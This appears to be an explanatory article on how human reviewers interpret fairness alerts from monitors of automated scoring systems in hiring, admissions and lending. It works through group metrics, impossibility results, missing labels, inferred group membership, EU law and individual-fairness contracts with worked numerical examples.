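# Human review of fairness alerts in high-risk automated decisions

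## The reviewer, the scoring system and the fairness alert

In human review of fairness alerts, a person checks a software warning that an automated system may be treating a group or an individual unfairly, and decides what to do about it. The automated system is a scoring system, software that gives each person a score or class on which a decision about them is based. A second piece of software, the fairness monitor, computes measures of fairness while the scoring system is in use. When a measure crosses a set limit, the monitor sends a fairness alert to the reviewer, the person an organisation has assigned to check the scoring system's outputs, with the power to change or stop them.

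Employers, lenders, universities and public agencies all use scoring systems. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, gives examples from public administration. The Austrian employment agency developed a prototype, the AMS algorithm, to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and help case workers decide who should get which support. Researchers showed that it discriminated against single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, among others. In France, the agency that pays family benefits scores recipients for the risk of fraud and error, and its caseworkers use the scores to choose whom to inspect. A case before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, alleges discrimination by sex, family status, age and disability.

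Such systems are high-risk in the ordinary sense that a wrong or unfair output can seriously harm someone's rights, health or livelihood. EU law uses the term more narrowly, for a category of systems listed in the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires people to oversee them. Oversight can take place before a system goes live, while it runs, or afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on oversight while the system runs, because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect.

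### One application from start to finish

*Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, follows several applicants to a computer science PhD programme at an imaginary university. The scoring system estimates how well one of them, Alexa, would do as a student, using her last university's place in an official ranking, her grade average and her result in a standardised test. Her score is low and falls below a fixed threshold. An employee named Unica rejects everyone below the threshold unless she suspects that the scoring was unfair, in which case she has to decide by hand.

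Checking the files of all 4,096 applicants for signs of unfairness would be slow and error-prone, so a fairness monitor runs after each score. The monitor searches for a synthetic counterpart, an invented person who closely resembles the applicant but whom the scoring system treats very differently. Alexa's counterpart has the same grades and test result, and his degree is from the university ranked one place below hers, yet his score would pass the threshold. Unica receives Alexa's score with a warning and the counterpart's details. Only three of the 4,096 applicants trigger a warning.

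Unica looks up the two universities. Most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike at the counterpart's. The ranking may therefore be a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. The law forbids unjustified disadvantage based on protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin. Unica can no longer reject Alexa on the low score alone. She has to read the file and decide for herself, and she may still turn Alexa down if the file is weak.

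A reviewer in her position can accept the output, query it by holding the decision while she seeks specific information, override it with her own decision, or escalate a suspected fault in the system to people who can change, restrict or suspend it. Often she will need to do more than one of these. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give university admissions as a case where it might be enough for the reviewer to disregard the output and then forward the problem to the system's provider.

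### Disparity, discrimination and two kinds of fairness

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whatever its cause. A well-known example comes from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the share whom COMPAS had marked as likely reoffenders differed widely between Black and White Americans. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to test its monitor.

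Discrimination is worse treatment, or a worse effect, that is tied to a protected characteristic and lacks sufficient justification. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, distinguishes two forms. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of their origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a warehouse that requires its packers to speak the local language like native speakers shuts out many immigrants for no good reason. A court that requires the same of its interpreters shuts out many of the same people, but can probably justify it. The disparity might be identical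 in both cases, so hiring numbers alone would not distinguish them.

Group fairness means that some rate, such as the selection rate or the error rate, is the same across groups. A bank that approves 60% of the women and 60% of the men who apply for a loan has equal selection rates. Its error rates may still differ, for instance if it rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar outputs. Two borrowers with the same income, debts and payment history who live one street apart should get nearly the same credit score. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) similarly describe individual fairness as comparing people who share the same attributes, whereas group fairness compares proportions across demographic groups. Defining "similar" is difficult because somebody has to decide which differences between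 people matter, and how much. Baum and colleagues regard how to choose suitable settings as an open research problem.

A system can have one kind of fairness without the other. Suppose the bank approves the most creditworthy 60% of men and the first 60% of women in alphabetical order. The approval rates match, but two women with near-identical finances can get opposite answers. Conversely, a system that scores similar people alike will still produce a disparity if the groups differ in the facts it scores.

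Monitors for group fairness work by counting. FairMon follows a stream of decisions, keeps a rate for each group, and issues a warning as soon as the gap between the rates exceeds a limit the user has set. It shows the rates as lines on a screen and marks each breach with a red vertical bar. Amazon's commercial monitor, SageMaker Clarify, works in batches. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Clarify recomputes its measures on each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when the confidence interval for a window (roughly, the range of values that the data support) falls outside an allowed range.

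### Where unfairness enters

An alert shows a difference but not its source. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), the longer study behind the admissions example, identifies five places where unfairness can enter a decision.

Unfairness can begin in the world, before anyone applies. Girls in Afghanistan whom the Taliban shut out of school start at a disadvantage, however carefully they are scored later. Unfairness can also enter with the input data, when a form omits something crucial or combines facts that should be separate. The system can add unfairness through a faulty algorithm or through training data that represent some group badly. Xenidis gives the example of a hiring algorithm that learns from past decisions skewed against women and continues to favour men. A person can then misread the output, for instance by treating an uncertain score as exact. Someone who reads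 a fair score correctly can still make an unfair decision because of conscious or unconscious prejudice.

The monitor in Alexa's case can detect only the unfairness that the system introduces, because it compares the system's inputs with its outputs and has no data on anything earlier or later. This limit is useful because it allows a finding about the system without one about the whole procedure. The study gives the example of an applicant with an excellent CV whom a system marks down because of age, and whom the employer rejects because it knows that the applicant forged a diploma. The rejection is not unfair, but the system is still faulty and may mark down another older applicant whose diploma is genuine.

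The restriction also has a drawback. Alexa's monitor detected a jump in the score between two neighbouring universities. If the system had instead deducted a few points for each step down the ranking, neighbouring universities would have had similar scores. The monitor would then probably have detected nothing, even if the universities at the bottom were mainly those that students of colour attend.

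A group monitor could detect that pattern, since it needs only the results and each person's group. But it can't separate the sources of unfairness. If it measures the system's outputs, the gap can combine unfairness from the world, the data and the system in unknown shares. If it measures final decisions, the gap also includes the effects of human reading and judgement.

Baumeister and colleagues found a similar case when they applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions for December 2025. The likelihood that software alone would moderate a piece of Italian or English content stayed above 90%. For German it often dropped below 80%, and it came close to 100% at weekends. They suggest that the differences between languages may reflect a shortage of moderators fluent in some of them. The weekend pattern also looks more like a result of staff schedules than a property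 of the software. If staffing explains these patterns, an engineer could have inspected the moderation software without finding the cause.

### Who receives which signal

Tracing a gap to its source can require knowledge of the applicants, the software and the law, and one person seldom has all three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides human oversight into at least three layers.

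In real-time oversight, a person can halt, modify or override a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with aggregate behaviour, often over days or weeks, by recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing the task and the organisation around it. For example, a designer might notice that a model's performance is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In a hospital, an officer might order retraining based on patient reports.

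Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting these layers and fill it in for an employer whose applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers. Another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the ratings to decide whom to interview in person, but may ignore them. The system's known weakness is that poor sound causes transcription errors, which can lower the rating and are more common when the applicant's first language is not English.

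| Layer | Person | Signals | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription error rate and audio quality for one applicant; accents and dialects that may confuse the system | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently; report the problem to the other two layers |
| Systemic | Technician | Dashboard of benchmarks and fairness metrics, with warnings when a value is out of bounds; shifts in ratings between subgroups | Warn the other two layers; stop the rating module |
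| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports from the hiring manager and the technician | Decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue; warn the other two layers; stop the rating module; propose a fix |

In this arrangement, the fairness metrics go to the technician, who is trained in technical benchmarks. The hiring manager knows the most about what makes a good applicant and has a tool that warns of poor sound and faulty transcripts, but hears about differences between groups only when the technician or the compliance officer passes on a warning. The compliance officer is trained in fairness but depends on the other two for reports. A group alert therefore has to pass from one person to another before anyone can judge it properly, and information can be lost on the way. When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they noticed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between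 two formally designated overseers. They also stress that the layers describe roles, so one person may hold more than one. Any of the three can be called a "reviewer" if they can see the alert and have the power to change or stop the outputs.

An alert about one person requires different work from an alert about a group. Alexa's alert concerned a particular applicant and included a comparison that Unica could check before any rejection went out. To do this, she needed some knowledge of universities and authority over a single file.

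A group alert concerns a rate and doesn't single out any applicant. The monitor needs many decisions before the rate means much, so some of those decisions may have taken effect by the time the alert arrives. Overriding one applicant's result would barely move the rate and would leave the cause in place. The reviewer has to find out whether the gap is more than chance, what produces it, and whether anything justifies it. If something is wrong, the remedy may well be a change to the system, which many reviewers cannot make themselves. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, similarly separate individual risks from aggregate ones, such as long-term discrimination, on platforms that match applicants to jobs. The interventions they list range from alerting a decision-maker or redoing a task to retraining or redesigning the system.

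Enough individual alerts can add up to a group-level problem. If there are three alerts among 4,096 applicants, Unica needs to look at those three files. If there were many alerts, or if they formed a worrying pattern, Baum and colleagues would have Unica make sure the university stops using the system until someone has found the cause, and report the findings to the system's developers or deployers.

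### The running example

The running example is an invented employer that uses a scoring system to decide which applicants advance to the next stage of hiring. In one month the system scores 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. It advances 240 applicants from group A (30%) and 44 from group B (22%). The employer's fairness monitor compares the two rates and sends an alert to the reviewer, who has no other information yet.

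## Reading an alert about a group

The alert in the running example is based on two selection rates, 30% for group A and 22% for group B. A monitor can combine them into a single number in more than one way, and the choice affects whether the reviewer receives an alert.

The simplest measure is the selection-rate difference. If P(advanced | A) stands for the share of group A that the system advances, then:

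selection-rate difference = P(advanced | A) − P(advanced | B) = 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

That is 8 percentage points. A system has demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, if the difference stays within a set limit. The impact ratio divides the rates instead:

impact ratio = P(advanced | B) / P(advanced | A) = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

The usual limit for the ratio is 0.80. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* traces this limit to the four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law, under which a group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate.

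The month's figures trigger an alert with that limit, but not with a limit of 10 points on the difference. The two measures differ most when few applicants are selected. For example, rates of 3% and 1% are only 2 points apart, but their ratio is 0.33. The ratio also depends on whether the monitor counts advancements or rejections. Group A's rejection rate is 70% and group B's is 78%, which gives a ratio of 0.90 for the same applicants and decisions. From here on, we assume that the employer's monitor uses the impact ratio of advancement rates with a limit of 0.80.

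With more than two groups, a common approach is to subtract the lowest selection rate from the highest, as in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Another variant, conditional statistical parity, compares only people who share a legitimate factor, such as the university department they applied to. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) that someone has to choose that factor in advance, from background knowledge.

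### Measures that need the true outcome

Selection rates leave out whether the applicants were any good. Equalised odds compares people whose true outcome is the same, and requires two gaps to stay within the limit:

true-positive gap = P(advanced | suitable, A) − P(advanced | suitable, B)

false-positive gap = P(advanced | unsuitable, A) − P(advanced | unsuitable, B)

Calibration starts from the score. A score is calibrated across groups if, for every value s:

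P(suitable | score s, A) = P(suitable | score s, B)

A recruiter can then read a score of 70 the same way whoever the applicant is. Predictive parity is a related measure in which this comparison covers only the people above the cut-off, taken together.

A system generally can't satisfy two common fairness criteria, equalised odds and calibration, if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable people. For example, a system gives each applicant in two groups of 100 a high or low score and advances the high scorers. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are suitable, so the score is calibrated.

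| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all advanced | 50, of whom 40 suitable | 20, of whom 16 suitable |
| Low scorers, all rejected | 50, of whom 10 suitable | 80, of whom 16 suitable |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

A suitable applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one from the other group. This can happen without anyone designing it. A smaller share of group B is suitable, so a larger share scores low. In both groups, one low scorer in five is suitable, so a larger share of group B's suitable applicants is rejected.

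The employer could try to repair this by advancing 80% of group B's suitable applicants too. It would then have to advance about 48 of B's 80 low scorers, picked at random, while advancing no low scorers from group A. About 38 of those 48 would be unsuitable.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of advanced people who are suitable, FNR the share of suitable people whom the system rejects, and FPR the share of unsuitable people whom it advances. Then:

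FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the equation means their FPRs must differ. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the gap in error rates either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score with base rates of 50% and 30%, where the groups' error rates differ at every common cut-off.

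The equation settles much of the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the score predicted equally well for both groups, and both were right about the numbers. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

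Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and showed that statistical parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of these conditions: equal score distributions, equal error rates, and equal meaning of a score. An alert on one measure may therefore occur because the system meets another, and the reviewer should find out which measure the developers designed it to meet.

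The conflict alone does not justify a large gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several of these measures at once when the researchers allowed small gaps. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) removes the imbalance in COMPAS's error rates by adjusting the high-risk and low-risk classifications separately, while keeping the scores calibrated. A developer who answers an alert by citing the impossibility results has explained why some gap exists, but not its size.

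Which fairness measure should take priority depends on what the score is used for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because the serious harm there is missing someone. For detention, it suggests equal false-positive rates, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a physician reads against a single cut-off, it suggests calibration. Hiring looks most like the screening case, at least from the applicant's side.

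Error rates can also change when nobody is treated differently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about detention. If more low-risk people enter the pool, the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not reoffend grows, so the false-positive rate falls. For example, if a court detains 10 of 50 people who would not reoffend, the rate is 20%. If another 50 such people enter the pool and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10%.

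The absence of alerts also proves little about whether a system is fair. Smola and Smola show that a system can pass any finite checklist of fairness measures while some other measure still reveals a difference between the groups. They count any difference in the groups' data as unfairness, which is closer to a disparity than to discrimination, but passing every check still does not guarantee that a system is fair.

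### How a monitor arrives at an alert

FairMon, the monitor by Baumeister and colleagues, is a useful one to take apart because its rules are short enough to read.

The monitor that raises an alert receives a record of each decision with an identifier, the person's group and the result. If the true outcome becomes known later, it arrives in a separate record, which the monitor matches to the first by the identifier.

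The monitor uses these records to compute conditional probabilities, such as the share of group A that the system advanced. The user writes the rule almost as it would appear in a textbook. For demographic parity, the rule is `abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`, where `a` means a good outcome, `g` means membership of one group, `¬g` means everyone else and `ε` is the limit.

The user then chooses whether the monitor uses the entire history or a sliding window, such as the last 30 days. A long history gives steadier rates, but a fault that began last week may hardly show in it.

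Rates based on few cases jump around. After a single rejection, a group's selection rate is 0%. To prevent false alarms at the start, FairMon can mix in a prior, an assumed rate with a chosen weight. Baumeister and colleagues gave the formula in their 2025 study:

estimated rate = (number advanced + prior × weight) / (number of applicants + weight)

In effect, the monitor adds imaginary applicants to each group. With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 24, it issued constant warnings from about the 85th time point for a simulated company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women. It issued no warnings for a simulated company that hired 50% of each.

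However, the prior can also suppress alerts after the early period. For COMPAS, Baumeister and colleagues used a prior of 0.5 with a weight of 100. In the running example, this gives (240 + 50)/900 = 32.2% for group A and (44 + 50)/300 = 31.3% for group B. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 0.9, mostly because 100 imaginary applicants count for much more among 200 real ones than among 800. A better prior would be the overall advancement rate of 28.4%, and the 2025 study allows the prior to follow the ratio of places to applicants. Even with that better prior, the impact ratio is 0.81, just above the limit, so the reviewer gets no alert about the gap.

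A prior's influence fades as data accumulate over the whole history, but it persists in a monthly window because each month has only about 200 applicants from group B.

The limit and the trigger come last. If the user has set a prior, FairMon compares the limit with the gap between the adjusted rates, not the raw ones.

#### COMPAS and Google Play

The 2025 study replayed real COMPAS screenings from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, as if they were arriving live. The monitor checked whether error rates differed between groups by more than 0.1, counting scores above 6 as high risk. It could not reach a result for the first two years, because COMPAS predicts over two years and a false positive can be confirmed only after that time has passed without a new offence. The monitor then established a violation in less than a month, and the gap in false-positive rates stayed far above the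 limit. FairMon later repeated the true-positive part of the test with a rule of 13 lines instead of 30.

Baumeister and colleagues argue that two years without a verdict matter little for a tool in long use. That is reasonable for the tool but less so for the defendants. The screenings in the dataset also span two years, so almost everyone in it had been scored before the first alert was possible. The alert is also expected given the base rates. It shows a real difference in who bears the errors, but it can't show whether a better score would have avoided that difference.

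The Google Play test has different limits. It compared languages of content, not groups of people, and it measured how often the decision was automatic, not how often it was wrong. The swings in the German share may also partly reflect small daily counts, since a share based on few items varies more, so a reviewer would want to see those counts before drawing strong conclusions from the swings. The rule printed for this test in the FairMon paper's appendix is a copy of the COMPAS rule, so a reader can't check whether a prior smoothed the lines.

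### What to read off first

Before asking what caused a gap, the reviewer needs six facts about the alert.

| Fact | In the running example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio of advancement rates, 0.73 | The same data give a difference of 8 points, or a ratio of 0.90 for rejections |
| Comparison group | Group A, the most favoured | With several groups, the highest and lowest rates may belong to groups the reviewer did not have in mind |
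| Window | One month | A longer window may hide a recent fault; a shorter one holds fewer people |
| Counts | 240 of 800 and 44 of 200 | The reviewer can recompute the raw rates without a prior, and later test for chance |
| Limit | 0.80 | The size of the breach depends on it |
| Who set the limit | Not in the alert | That person should know what the limit was meant to catch |

The last row matters because the EU AI Act mentions unfair bias without specifying any fairness metric, as *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes. Someone at the employer or its supplier therefore chose the metric and the limit, perhaps by leaving a default in place. The paper proposes a public dashboard that would include the time of the data, the name of the dataset and the number of people affected. An alert could easily include the same fields.

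An error range would help too. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that update both the estimate and its error bounds after every event. One example tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores as a bank lends. Each default lowers the borrower's score and therefore the group's average. FairMon plots a single estimate per group, so its user has to judge the uncertainty from the counts.

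### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Missing outcomes are a deeper problem for error-rate measures than delayed ones. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a true-positive gap computed from accepted people alone can be badly misleading. Every suitable person in that set was accepted, so the true-positive rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero.

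Suppose the employer learns that 180 of the 240 people it advanced from group A were suitable, and 33 of the 44 from group B. The monitor divides 180 by 180 and 33 by 33, and gets 100% for both groups. Now suppose the rejected applicants included another 60 suitable people from group A and 33 from group B. The employer would then have advanced 180 of the 240 suitable applicants from group A (75%) and 33 of the 66 from group B (50%). Waiting longer would not reveal this difference, because the employer never sees the rejected applicants at work.

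A monitor can fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that the second model's errors affect the estimate more for a group with more rejections. If the second model underestimates the suitability of group B's rejected applicants by 10 points, and 78% of group B were rejected, the estimate for the whole group is 7.8 points too low. Their method lets the system accept some people it would otherwise reject, so that it can learn from their real outcomes. In their partly simulated tests, it did about as well on fairness as a system that had every outcome. An employer could do something similar by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system rejects.

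Many monitors don't account for the delay between a decision and its outcome. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a borrower's repayment may come well after the loan, but assume for simplicity that both happen at once.

Selection rates can be calculated without outcome data. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as a reason why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity. In hiring, the first alert will therefore usually concern selection rates. If a monitor has never issued an alert about error rates, the reviewer should check whose outcomes it had data on before treating that as reassuring.

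### Missing or inferred group membership

Every formula so far requires data on who belongs to which group, which often nobody has recorded. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, but also forbids them to discriminate by race. Regulators and researchers have therefore inferred race from other data. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with how common a person's surname is in each racial group and updates that with the racial make-up of the area where the person lives. US regulators used inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, despite strong objections to basing legal action on it.

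Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that errors in inferred group membership shrink the measured gap between groups, even when the inferences are highly accurate. Each inferred group contains some people who belong elsewhere, so its measured rate is a blend of the true rates.

In the running example, suppose the monitor infers group membership and classifies 90% of applicants correctly, mistaking 50 people from group A for members of B and 50 from B for members of A. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, the advancement rate is 24% for inferred group B and 29.5% for inferred group A. The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.81, so the monitor raises no alert.

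Errors that are related to the scores can widen the measured gap instead. A method that relies on addresses will tend to mistake members of B in richer, mostly-A areas for members of A, and members of A in poorer areas for members of B. Suppose the 50 misplaced people from B advance at 40%, and the 50 misplaced people from A at 10%. The method is still 90% accurate, but the measured rates are now 31.9% for A and 14.5% for B, a gap of 17 points, while the true gap is 8.

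Using car insurance premiums, Xin and colleagues compared inferred with self-reported race for voters in North Carolina and found that relying on inferred race could understate or overstate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) adds that the result depends on how sure the method must be before it assigns a person to a group, a setting that few readers of an alert would think to ask about. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), the true disparity generally cannot be determined from inferred membership alone, so a monitor that has no better data should give a range of possible disparities.

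Self-reported data avoid these errors but may be incomplete. If many applicants decline to answer, the monitor computes its rates only from those who answered, so the alert should show how many people the rates exclude.

### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts employers from recording ethnic origin, even to check for bias. Ethnic origin, like health and political opinions, is a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so monitoring for gaps between men and women is legally much simpler.

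Until July 2026, the AI Act's own exception for detecting bias covered only the providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced that exception with Article 4a. The new article also covers the organisations that use these systems, called deployers, and extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems. According to the recitals, deployers are included because the way they use a system can also cause harmful bias.

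The employer in the running example is a deployer. It may now process data on ethnic origin, exceptionally, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions, on top of ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
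- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have sufficed.

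Article 4a permits deployers to run such checks but does not require them to. Its chapter of the Act already applies, while most duties for high-risk hiring systems begin on 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 to keep the "strictly necessary" test. The final text includes it.

Inferring ethnic origin from surnames probably doesn't avoid these conditions, since an inferred origin is still information about a person's origin. Because of these conditions, an employer may well decide that the reviewer needs only the totals. She will then know that 44 of 200 people from group B advanced, but not which files are theirs. The ban on sharing also makes it hard to send individual records to the system's supplier, so a report of a suspected fault may have to rely on rates and counts.

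## Reading an alert about one person

A monitor for individual fairness can raise an alert about a single application. It checks whether the scoring system would give a very different score to a very similar person, so it doesn't need true outcomes or data on anyone's group. But it does need numbers for how similar two applicants are and how far apart their scores may be, which people usually leave vague.

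### From a constant to a fairness contract

The best-known condition for individual fairness comes from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who published it in 2012. It uses two distances. The input distance measures how much two people differ in the data that the system receives about them, and the output distance measures how much their scores differ. The condition is:

output distance ≤ L × input distance

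L is a constant that someone sets in advance. If L is 5, two applicants at an input distance of 1 may have scores up to 5 points apart, and two at a distance of 4 may have scores up to 20 points apart.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), who devised the monitor in the admissions example, found this condition hard to use on a live system. It covers every pair of possible inputs, including inputs describing people who could never exist or will never apply, and a system that would mistreat only those people harms nobody. A monitor also can't compare each applicant with every possible input, because there may be enormously many.

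Biewer and colleagues also object that a single constant can't allow a small jump in the scores while forbidding a large one that is equally steep. They illustrate this with an invented hiring system that combines five marks, each between 0 and 1, into an overall score between 0 and 1. An applicant with a skills mark of 0.20 scores 0.53. Another applicant with a skills mark of 0.19 and otherwise identical marks scores 0.50, because the job requires a minimum of skills. They regard this small jump as normal. The distance between the two applicants' inputs is only 0.0045, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow it.

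In a second version of the system, the first applicant scores 0.67, and someone with a skills mark of 0.13 scores 0.49. They regard this gap of 0.18 as unfair. But the input distance is now 0.031, so with L at 6.7 the condition allows a gap of up to 0.21, and the gap passes.

Their solution is to replace L with a function f, which sets a permitted difference for each input distance:

output distance ≤ f(input distance)

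The new condition applies only to pairs that include a real applicant. The two distance measures and f together form a fairness contract. Whoever writes the contract should generally do so without considering the particular applicants, because limits tailored to certain people could make the monitor unfair.

For the hiring system, Biewer and colleagues set f to 0.001 plus a multiple of the input distance. The multiple is 8 for distances up to 0.01, 4 for distances up to 0.1, and 2 beyond that. The first pair's scores may differ by up to 0.037, so their gap of 0.03 passes. The second pair's scores may differ by up to 0.126, so their gap of 0.18 breaches the contract.

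A contract like this could even catch some of the gradual declines that Alexa's monitor would probably miss, where the score drops by a few points with each step down the university ranking. Comparisons between neighbouring universities would pass, but the total gap between two distant ones could exceed the limit.

The example also shows how easily an arbitrary limit can enter a contract. At a distance of 0.01, f drops from 0.081 to 0.041. The contract therefore lets the scores of two people just under that distance differ by about twice as much as those of two people just over it, although the first two are more alike. Biewer and colleagues offer this f only as an illustration. In a real contract, a reviewer would need to see f to know whether an alert resulted from a sudden drop like this one.

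### The fairness score and the search

The monitor's fairness score, F, is the permitted difference minus the actual one:

F = f(input distance) − output distance

Suppose Alexa scores 48, her synthetic counterpart scores 63, and the contract permits a difference of 5. Then F = 5 − 15 = −10. A negative F means the pair breaches the contract.

The monitor then divides F by the permitted difference to get a normalised score, which here is −10 / 5 = −2. This means the gap is three times the permitted difference. In general, a score of −n means the gap is n + 1 times the permitted difference. Pairs that meet the contract score between 0 and 1.

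To find a counterpart, the monitor searches for the invented person with the lowest F. It starts with the applicant's own data, changes them, and runs the scoring system on the result. If F falls, the monitor continues from the new person. If F rises, it may still continue from there, but a larger rise makes this less likely. Accepting some rises helps because the search may have to pass through people with a higher F to reach the one with the lowest.

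When time runs out, the monitor gives the reviewer the applicant's score, the normalised fairness score, and the counterpart with the lowest F, along with that counterpart's score. The monitor only has to run the scoring system and doesn't need access to its workings, so an employer could in principle use it on a product whose maker keeps those workings secret.

Suppose the search tries three invented people for Alexa:

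| Invented person | Score | Gap from Alexa's 48 | Permitted gap | F | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 63 | 15 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Y | 54 | 6 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Z | 51 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

The reviewer would receive only X, because the search selects the lowest F before normalising it. Yet Y is more like Alexa, and the gap between Y's score and Alexa's is six times the limit. Normalising can also make a small gap look large. For example, a gap of 3 points with a limit of 1 gives −2, the same as X. The reviewer should therefore always read the two original scores as well.

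### Three alerts among 4,096 applicants

Besides Alexa, whose low score would have ruled her out, Baum and colleagues describe two flagged applicants, John and Eugene, whom the system seems to have scored too high. F measures the size of a gap but not its direction, so the reviewer must check which of the two scores is higher.

John has an average score and would go through to the next stage. His counterpart scores much lower. Unica reads John's file and finds a degree from an infamous online university, a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13%. She concludes that he is unlikely to succeed in the programme and rejects him. Without the alert, a fault in the system would have given him an unfair advantage.

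Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is too high for his university, grades and test result. But he would have gone through even with a lower score, so she leaves his result unchanged.

The three applicants need different responses because the unfairness affects them differently. Alexa would lose her chance, John would get one that his file doesn't support, and Eugene's result would be the same either way. Leaving Eugene's result alone is right only because the university uses the score just to decide who passes. If it also gave scholarships to the highest scorers, another applicant could lose one because of his inflated score. Unica still has a reason to report the fault behind Eugene's score, since it could affect someone else.

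John's case also shows that the monitor can't detect an error the system makes for all similar applicants. It flagged John because a similar person scored much lower. If the system had overrated everyone with a file like his, their scores would have been consistent and the monitor would not have raised an alert. It would also miss a system that underrated a whole set of similar applicants.

### What the score can and can't prove

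A negative score proves a breach of the contract, even if the search was short, because the monitor has run the scoring system on both people and measured the gap. This assumes that the system always gives the same score for the same input, which may not be true of some systems, such as those that use a language model to rate CVs. A reviewer of such a system should have it score both people again before relying on the alert.

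A breach of the contract is not necessarily discrimination, because there may be a good reason for the jump in the output. Suppose a hospital scores applicants for nursing jobs, and the law requires at least 60% in a licensing exam. Two applicants with exam results of 59% and 60% are nearly identical on paper, but the hospital can lawfully employ only the second. The monitor would raise an alert, and the reviewer could accept the output.

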